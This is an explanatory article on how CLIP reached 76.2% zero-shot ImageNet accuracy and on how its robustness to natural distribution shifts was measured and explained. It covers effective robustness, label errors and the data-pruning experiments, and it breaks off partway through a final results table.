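# CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy and its robustness to distribution shift

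## How CLIP classified ImageNet without its labels, and what the 76.2% means

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million pictures collected from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. Most earlier image classifiers could choose only among the categories in their training data, but CLIP can sort pictures into any categories a user writes down. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that their best CLIP model assigned 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, to the right class without having trained on ImageNet's labelled images. This matched the score of ResNet-50, a well-known network from 2015 that had trained on all of those labelled images, though models released since CLIP have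 scored higher. CLIP also lost less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models when the test pictures changed in style or origin.

Sorting images into a dataset's classes from the class names alone, without training on that dataset's labelled images, is called zero-shot classification.

### ImageNet and supervised training

ImageNet dates from 2009. ImageNet-1k, the version that researchers normally test on, followed in 2012 for a competition. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million labelled training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never published the test labels, so most people report accuracy on the validation images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the dataset's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and gathered candidate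 pictures for each class from the web. They then paid crowd workers to confirm that the named object was in each picture, without giving them alternative labels to choose from.

In supervised training, a network receives a labelled image and computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the labelled class's score relative to the others. After many passes through the training set, researchers run the network on the validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. From here on, "accuracy" without a qualifier means top-1.

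### How CLIP learned from captions

OpenAI built its own training set, WebImageText, and has not released it. The company searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and also included all of WordNet's synonym sets. ImageNet's classes are WordNet synonym sets too, so the searches covered their names. "Zero-shot" here means that OpenAI did not train CLIP on ImageNet's labeled images, though the training data may have included other pictures of the same classes, such as piers and polecats.

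CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. Training uses batches of N = 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch, the program scales all the embeddings to unit length and computes the cosine similarity of every image embedding with every text embedding. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These values form an N × N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and a little over a billion mismatches elsewhere.

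Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a symmetric cross-entropy:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the text that belongs to image i from 32,768 options. The second measures how well it picks the image that belongs to text i. The loss falls when true pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less similar, and each training step adjusts both encoders to reduce it.

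Radford and colleagues chose this matching task to reduce the compute needed for training. Their first model, trained to write out the captions, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained. Replacing word prediction with matching made learning another four times more efficient. The largest transformer image encoder, ViT-L/14, still took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. OpenAI then trained it for one more pass through the data at a higher resolution of 336 pixels, and this final version achieved the 76.2% accuracy.

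### From class names to a classifier

CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a short text, or prompt, for each class, and the text encoder embeds each one. CLIP then predicts the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. The example below uses an image of a suspension bridge, three classes and invented similarities. The scale factor is 100, the maximum OpenAI allowed.

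| Prompt | Cosine similarity | After scaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a suspension bridge. | 0.27 | 27 | 70.5% |
| A photo of a pier. | 0.26 | 26 | 25.9% |
| A photo of a cliff. | 0.24 | 24 | 3.5% |

The last column comes from a softmax, which raises e to the power of each scaled similarity and divides by the sum. For the bridge, this gives e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁶ + e²⁴) ≈ 0.705. The softmax does not change which class ranks first, but it can turn a gap of 0.01 in similarity into a fairly confident answer. For ImageNet the procedure is the same with 1,000 classes. The text embeddings do not depend on the image, so the program computes them once and reuses them for all 50,000 validation images. They act as the weights of a linear classifier, which would ordinarily be learned from labelled examples.

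With this method, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy. The closest earlier system, Visual N-Grams (2017), scored images against a dictionary of short phrases and got 11.5% on ImageNet. Much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI says CLIP used ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the training compute. The method seems to have helped as well, because when Radford and colleagues trained a small CLIP on the same photo collection as Visual N-Grams, it matched the 11.5% within a day on a single graphics processor.

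The wording of the text prompts noticeably affected CLIP's accuracy. The web captions it was trained on are rarely a single word, and putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 percentage points over the bare name. OpenAI then wrote 80 prompts per class, such as "A photo of a big {label}", and averaged their embeddings, which added another 3.5 points. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) re-tested the same model in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. They measured 69.84% with WordNet's original class names and no surrounding text, and 77.01% with OpenAI's revised names and seven averaged prompts, so changing only the text made a difference of about seven points.

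A linear classifier trained with labels on CLIP's frozen features, known as a linear probe, needed 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 in all, to match CLIP's zero-shot score on ImageNet. Trained on the full training set, the probe reached 85.4%. CLIP's image encoder therefore captured a good deal about ImageNet's classes that the prompts did not extract.

### The comparison with ResNet-50

OpenAI's claim that CLIP matched "the original ResNet-50" is accurate, but the two models differ in much more than their use of labels. The best CLIP model scored 76.2%, and its image encoder is far larger than a ResNet-50. OpenAI also trained a CLIP model with a slightly modified ResNet-50 as its image encoder, which scored 59.6%. That score is calculated from *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (2021), which introduced a variant of CLIP that needs less data and reports 60.4% for its own ResNet-50 version,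 0.8 points above OpenAI's.

The supervised baseline has also improved. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.4% by changing only how they trained it. They used 600 passes through the data instead of the original 90, stronger alterations of the training images, and a different loss.

| Model | Trained on ImageNet's labels? | ImageNet accuracy |
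|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | No | 59.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 encoder | No | 68.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 encoder at 336 pixels | No | 76.2% |
| Linear probe on that last model | Yes | 85.4% |
| Supervised ResNet-50, original recipe | Yes | 75.3% |
| Supervised ResNet-50, standard PyTorch version | Yes | 76.1% |
| Supervised ResNet-50, 2021 recipe | Yes | 80.4% |

With roughly the same architecture, CLIP trails the well-trained supervised network by about 21 points. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats a similar result for zero-shot CLIP and supervised ResNets as a comparison of two systems, not a controlled test of architecture or data. The 76.2% seems best read the same way. It shows that a large enough model trained on enough captions can match the accuracy of a 2015 classifier without using ImageNet's labels. That doesn't mean a network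 of a given size learns as much about ImageNet's classes from captions as from labels, and the ResNet-50 figures suggest it learns considerably less.

The quantity of captions mattered a great deal. To test whether WebImageText had some special quality, Radford and colleagues compared it with YFCC100M, a public set of 100 million Flickr photos. Many of those photos have only camera file names as titles, and keeping just the ones with English titles or descriptions in natural language left about 15 million, a subset now known as YFCC-15M. The researchers trained one CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on this subset and another on an equally large part of WebImageText. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 31.3% for the Flickr model and 27.6% for the WebImageText model. Averaged over OpenAI's full set of test datasets, the two were almost level, at 29.6% and 30.0%, although results on individual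 datasets differed sharply. The Flickr model scored 19.9% on a dataset of bird species, against 4.5% for the WebImageText model, presumably because Flickr users photograph more birds. On a dataset of car models, it scored 3.8% against 10.9%.

OpenAI concluded that the main advantage of WebImageText was its size. This is consistent with the results: a ResNet-50 encoder trained on all 400 million pairs reached 59.6%, more than double the 27.6% of the model trained on fewer pairs. However, both models made 32 passes through their data, so the one with more pairs also got about 27 times as much training. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

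### Knowledge of ImageNet that entered by other routes

OpenAI used ImageNet's labels to check CLIP's accuracy during development. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets", and that someone facing a new task would not have thousands of labelled examples to check against. This is milder than training on the labels, because the network's weights did not change in response to them. But developers could still keep whichever design or wording scored best on the benchmark, and the choice of wording affects accuracy by seven points.

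CLIP's training data may also have included copies of test images. OpenAI searched for near-duplicates across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely shifted a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. This contamination seems to have had little effect, though OpenAI could not check how many duplicates its detector missed among the 400 million training images.

A zero-shot classifier's only information about a class is its name, so ambiguous names cause errors. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and CLIP cannot tell them apart when the prompt is the bare word. A supervised network avoids this problem because it learns each class from labelled images, with a number rather than a name as the label. Kisel and colleagues found in CLIP's published code that OpenAI had rewritten many of the names, a step the CLIP paper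 does not spell out. They measured the effect of wording on OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation. Accuracy on the class "sorrel", which in ImageNet means a horse of a certain colour but in ordinary English more often means a plant, rose from 0% to 98% when the prompt became "common sorrel horse".

That correction seems fair, as it only clarifies what the class means. Others are harder to defend. Kisel and colleagues raised accuracy on "canoe" from 48% to 100% by renaming the class "kayak", because every validation image in it shows a kayak. The new name is wrong for the class, and one can discover that it works better only by looking at the images or the scores.

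Many class names still cause problems after OpenAI's edits. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined a CLIP model with 64.2% top-1 and 89.4% top-5 accuracy. For about a quarter of test images, the right class was among the top five but not first. Some of these misses came from the class names. For example, "tusker" tends to lose to "Asian elephant" because it doesn't contain the word "elephant".

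### When the label is wrong

Some of the errors counted against CLIP come from flaws in ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) pointed out that many images contain several prominent objects while the benchmark accepts only one answer, and that a few pairs of classes are practically identical. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), the most thorough recount so far, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They found that a third of the images deserved more than one label, and that 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class, so no answer could be right. One image labelled "pier" actually shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a classifier that answered "suspension bridge" would have been marked wrong.

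Such errors lower some models' scores more than others. On the corrected labels, three zero-shot models of CLIP's general design gained 2.3 to 3.0 points, while four models trained with ImageNet's labels gained 0.05 to 1.2. This is probably because the training labels came from much the same process as the validation labels, so supervised networks learn the biases of that process along with the classes. The best supervised model in the test stayed ahead, but its lead over the best zero-shot model shrank from 4.6 points to 2.4. The new scoring is also more lenient, since it accepts any valid label for an image.

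CLIP was not among those models, but Volkov and colleagues tested it in their 2025 study on the approximately 73% of validation images whose labels earlier annotators had agreed on. It scored 87.10%, ten points higher than on the full set. Images that annotators agree on also tend to be easier, so better labels can explain only part of that rise.

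## How robustness was measured, and how CLIP scored on five shifted test sets

Supervised networks partly learn patterns specific to how ImageNet was made, so their accuracy may drop on pictures from elsewhere. A natural distribution shift is a change in test images that comes from how people made or collected real pictures, rather than from digital alterations such as added noise or blur. OpenAI tested CLIP on seven test sets with natural shifts, two of which consist of video frames. The other five have become the usual test sets for measuring this kind of robustness, and *TRACER* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning CLIP-like models, describes testing on them as standard practice.

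### The five test sets

All five use ImageNet's classes or a subset of them, so researchers can run an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift. It is a new test set for the same classes, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. People classify the old and new images about equally well. But Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and every one was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set.

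Two of the sets show depictions of objects instead of real objects. ImageNet-R (for "renditions") covers 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Sketches lack most colour and texture but keep an object's shape, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP* (2026) points out, so a classifier that relies on fur or paintwork does badly on them.

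ObjectNet is a set of photographs whose makers controlled the objects' pose and background and the camera's viewpoint (*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, 2026). A familiar object may therefore appear at an odd angle or in an unusual place. Researchers score only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. One critic found problems with its labels, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them. CLIP cannot have trained on copies of these photographs, because OpenAI had finished collecting its training data before they came out.

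ImageNet-A is harder to interpret. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures of 200 classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, ran a ResNet-50 on them, and kept only the ones it got wrong, so that ResNet-50 scores about zero by construction. Networks with a similar design and the same training data make many of the same mistakes, so they also score close to zero. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than a ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate for random guessing among 200 classes. Above that point, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A very low score may therefore mostly reflect a model's similarity to the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

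### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on shifted test sets too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and a second with 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard set, while the first model's drops only 5. They wanted a robustness measure on which the first model would score higher, so they needed to know what shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy.

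They worked this out empirically, by evaluating 204 models in 213 test conditions. The 78 ordinary classifiers, which had trained only on ImageNet and without any technique for improving robustness, served as the baseline. When the researchers plotted these models' ImageNet accuracy against their shifted accuracy, the points fell close to a straight line, provided that both axes used the logit scale:

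logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

This scale stretches the range near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and close on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95), even though the models ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to the much newer EfficientNets.

The line gives a prediction β for any ImageNet accuracy x:

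β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model f beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In this formula, acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. When a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet images from those classes. Because the trend for ImageNet-A bends, the researchers fitted a separate line on each side of the bend.

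An intervention can raise ρ and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both test sets but lowers it less on the shifted one. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had the intervention with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small pixel changes designed to fool it, shows why both measures matter. On a test that counts a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5. They were therefore less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

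Most proposed robustness techniques did little on natural shifts. Resistance to digital corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.24. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, usually by very little. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained up to about 1.5, and an EfficientNet-L2 that used 300 million extra images from Google gained 1.1. The quantity of data doesn't seem to explain these gains, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection fell slightly below the line, at −0.2. Shrinking ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left the models on the line.

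ImageNet-R was a partial exception, because some models with extra training data reached an effective robustness as high as 29.1 points on it. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the Instagram collection may contain paintings and drawings, which would make the test less of a shift for those models than for the others.

### CLIP's scores

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* (Fang, Wortsman and colleagues) gives CLIP's lead on each test set in whole points. The ResNet-101 scores below are CLIP's scores minus those leads, so they are approximate. Noisy Student, the EfficientNet-L2 mentioned above, was one of the strongest classifiers available when CLIP came out.

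| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Linear probe on CLIP | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | about 64% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-R | about 38% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 25% | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| ObjectNet | about 32% | 72.3% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-A | about 3% | 77.2% | 75.3% | 84.9% |

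CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is easy to estimate. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-101 with exactly 76.2% on ImageNet, probably the same network. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only 0.08 points, which puts it almost on the line, so β(76.2%) is about 64%. CLIP's effective robustness is then 70.1 − 64, or about 6 points, nearly three times the ResNet-152's 2.1 points. CLIP also loses about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, half the ResNet-101's loss of about 12.

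CLIP's leads on the other four sets are much larger, between 35 and 74 points, but harder to interpret. ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A cover only some of the classes, and two models with equal accuracy over all 1,000 classes may differ on a subset. The 74-point lead on ImageNet-A is largely due to the filtering, which lowers a ResNet-101's accuracy far more than CLIP's. OpenAI thought the gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected a large amount of creative content in CLIP's training data.

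Comparing CLIP with a ResNet-101 also overstates its lead over earlier models. A network trained on the Instagram images had already scored 80.0% on ImageNet-R and 59.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP improved on the best earlier results by about 9 points and 1 point respectively. CLIP did better on both sets even though its ImageNet accuracy was ten points below that network's 86.4%. Noisy Student was more accurate than CLIP on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, so it would have been the better choice for classifying pictures like those, regardless of its effective robustness.

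OpenAI said in *CLIP*, its January 2021 post announcing the model, that the model closed the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets, and it would be zero for a perfectly robust model. The 75% figure is the largest reduction that any CLIP model achieved relative to ImageNet-trained models. Results vary considerably around the average, as the 50% figure for ImageNetV2 shows.

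The average also includes the two video sets, whose classes are broader than ImageNet's. ImageNet has no class for "person", so researchers using a standard classifier have to pool its predictions for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers to recognise one. With CLIP they can use "person" as a class name. OpenAI found that building a separate zero-shot classifier from each test set's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets. This is a practical advantage of CLIP, but it has more to do with matching labels than with recognising unfamiliar pictures.

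### What happens when CLIP learns from ImageNet's labels

OpenAI's explanation for the gap was that ordinary models "cheat" by optimising only for the benchmark. To check this, the company took the CLIP linear probe that had been trained on all of ImageNet's labelled images and tested it on the shifted sets.

The probe's 85.4% on ImageNet was 9.2 points above the zero-shot score, a gain that OpenAI equated with roughly three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy on ImageNetV2, the set that most resembles ImageNet, rose by 5.8 points. It fell most on ImageNet-R, by 4.7 points, and on ObjectNet, by 3.8. The drop was 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and the video sets hardly changed. (The table implies a fall of 6.1 on ObjectNet, because its zero-shot score uses ObjectNet's own class names, which were worth 2.3 points. The 3.8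 comes from using ImageNet's names before and after.)

Even a probe trained on just 16 labelled images per class, which only matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, was less robust than zero-shot CLIP, and effective robustness kept shrinking as OpenAI added labelled images. These results fit the cheating hypothesis but don't prove it. OpenAI acknowledged that CLIP's large and varied training data, or its use of language, might explain the robustness instead.

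How much robustness CLIP keeps after being adapted to ImageNet depends partly on which models it is compared with. OpenAI wrote that the benefit was almost entirely gone after full supervision, meaning that the adapted model was about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models, some of which had trained on far more than ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with networks of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. The fine-tuned models had lost some of their effective robustness but still had a significant amount for almost all pretraining sets.

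Fine-tuning changes the image encoder's weights and can reduce accuracy on shifted test sets more than a linear probe does. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/16) raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but cut accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6% and on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 36.6%. WiSE-FT, a 2022 method that averages the fine-tuned weights with the original zero-shot weights, recovered about four fifths of both losses and raised ImageNet accuracy further, to 82.5%. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead penalised the network during fine-tuning when its outputs varied in complicated ways between training images. This raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 53.7% to 55.3%.

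### The choice of reference test set

Effective robustness depends on a reference test set, which is ImageNet in all of the work above. This is reasonable when every model has trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that it is misleading when some models have trained on other data.

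One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photos. It also used a second reference test set, made up of held-out YFCC images that were automatically labelled by matching their captions to ImageNet's class names. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models, so the YFCC models looked more robust. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against accuracy on the YFCC test set, the order reversed and the ImageNet models looked more robust.

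A model usually does worse on a reference set that differs from its training data. A low reference score leads to a low predicted score on the shifted set, which the model can then easily beat. On this view, part of CLIP's effective robustness may come from being relatively weak on ImageNet.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies, x and y, one for each training distribution:

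β(x, y) = expit( wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are both reference accuracies, so the fit is a plane instead of a line. To fit the plane, the researchers trained models on ImageNet alone, on image-text pairs alone, and on mixtures of the two in various proportions. They did this once with YFCC-15M and once with 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. They used the same shifted sets as before, but left out ImageNet-A because of its filtering.

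| Training data | Average effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | Average effective robustness, two references |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| LAION | 5.96 points | −0.00 points |

The two-reference predictions were also far more accurate in some cases. Among the models in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained about 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy (R² = 0.216), while ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on LAION images together explained 98%.

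Some of the advantage remained on ImageNet-R for larger LAION-trained models that Shi and colleagues downloaded from OpenCLIP and had not used to fit the plane. With ImageNet as the only reference, these models had an effective robustness of 39.8 points on ImageNet-R and 38.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch. With two references, it fell to 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and to slightly below zero on ImageNet-Sketch.

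The method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the original CLIP while WebImageText is private. It also assumes that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another more than any of them resembles the shifted sets. That is doubtful for LAION and ImageNet-R, since a broad sample of the web probably includes many cartoons and paintings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such test sets may be less of a shift for web-trained models.

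Crabbé and colleagues knew of this objection but kept ImageNet as their reference because they wanted to study shifts away from ImageNet in particular. That seems defensible, since CLIP recognises sketches and odd viewpoints much better than an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy, and changing the reference set doesn't alter those scores. However, the two-reference results undermine the stronger idea that CLIP-style training makes a model better at handling pictures unlike any it has trained on.

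One of OpenAI's own tests supports the same conclusion. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, but it correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy dataset. A simple linear classifier on the raw pixels did better. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for images similar to MNIST's and found almost none.

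## Experiments on what made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from ImageNet-trained classifiers in several ways, so OpenAI's results could not show which differences made it robust. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of language during training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image to its own caption. They did not test the network's architecture or size because OpenAI had already found that neither affected the robustness of its CLIP models. They examined whether each candidate changed effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

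### Testing the five candidates

Training set size was the easiest explanation to rule out. Fang and colleagues relied on Taori and colleagues' finding that training on less of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged, and on a similar result from 2021. However, ImageNet has only 1.28 million images, so training on less of it is a limited test of the effect of growing a training set to CLIP's 400 million.

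To test the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels, so they built a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. This let them retrieve the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The class name appears in this text for 94% of these images.

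They then trained a small CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on these images and their Flickr text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and the caption-trained model 31.5%, but on most of the shifted test sets both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted set. Learning from captions lowered accuracy without adding robustness. The caption-trained model scored 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.0% on ImageNet-A, so a difference in robustness would be hard to detect on those two sets. ImageNetV2, where it scored 24.0%, is a better test.

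Half a million Flickr captions may also be too few to teach a text encoder much. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on all 400 million captions, and a randomly initialized image encoder. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The prompt experiments covered over a hundred variants on a trained CLIP model. The variants used OpenAI's templates, no templates, or random words around the class name, and they differed in the source of the class names and the number of templates and synonyms. Some variants raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on the original and shifted test sets.

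Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used an algorithm to search for the prompt words that worked best on ImageNet's training images. For CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 65.2%, while accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.1% on ImageNet-R and hardly changed on ImageNet-Sketch.

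The contrastive loss can be tested without language. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each picture and trains a network to match them. Fang and colleagues evaluated three image-only methods of this general kind, all trained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness in any of them. They also trained a CLIP model on all of ImageNet with captions such as "a photo of a {label}". It reached 76.6%, about the same as OpenAI's best model, but was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. This is probably their strongest evidence that the loss isn't what made CLIP robust, since the model has CLIP's loss, a text encoder and CLIP's accuracy, and lacks only the web data.

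The remaining possible explanation was the training distribution. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photos, lie above the ImageNet line, so Fang and colleagues tried to get the same result from those photos with as little language as possible. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR. Then they searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept only the images that matched exactly one class. They fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the resulting 1.7 million labelled images, about 11% of the set.

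| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification by matched class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second was trained with crude labels and no language model. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. In their view, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web pictures without paying anyone to label them.

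This seems well supported for small models. It is less certain for OpenAI's models, because the two main caption-trained models in these experiments scored only 31.5% and 37.9% on ImageNet, at most half of CLIP's 76.2%, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison on WebImageText. If rich captions start to help only at a larger scale, these experiments would have missed it. Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the only reference also applies to the comparison between YFCC models and ImageNet models, but not to the comparison between the two YFCC models.

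### Which property of the data matters

"Training distribution" is a broad answer, since two image collections can differ in many ways. Fang and colleagues emphasised diversity but did not measure it. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) combined training data from several sources and found that the resulting model's effective robustness fell between those of models trained on each source alone. A mixture is usually more diverse than its parts, so if only diversity mattered, one would expect the mixture to produce the most robust model.

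CLIP may also have been robust because it had trained on pictures very similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, the 400-million-pair version of LAION. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's validation images, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

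OpenAI found near-duplicates in WebImageText for a median of 2.2% of the images in each test set. To estimate their effect, it compared CLIP's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy on the images without near-duplicates. The largest estimated benefit on any dataset was 0.6 points. Wang, Jia and colleagues say this analysis is not rigorous enough, because the duplicated images may differ from the rest of the test set in other ways. When they removed test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a Flickr dataset partly included in CLIP's training data, accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell. Their check has much the same weakness, because the removed images may have been easier to classify.

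Duplicates alone cannot explain much of CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch. If they make up about 3% of the test set, they can add at most about 3 points to a model's score, and CLIP led by about 35. But a training picture can help without being a copy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a near-duplicate.

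They therefore removed similar pictures as well as copies. As their measure of similarity, s, they took the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings from a CLIP image encoder. For each test image t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture x that was closer to t than that:

delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all ImageNet training images z

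After this pruning, no test image had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet's training set. The researchers started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which they had already removed duplicates. They added ImageNet's training images with simple captions so that both collections would be equally similar to the test set, rather than LAION being less similar. Then they trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder from scratch on each pruned set.

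| Pruned against | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 44.1% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 59.6% | 69.5% | 46.9% | 45.1% | 23.4% |
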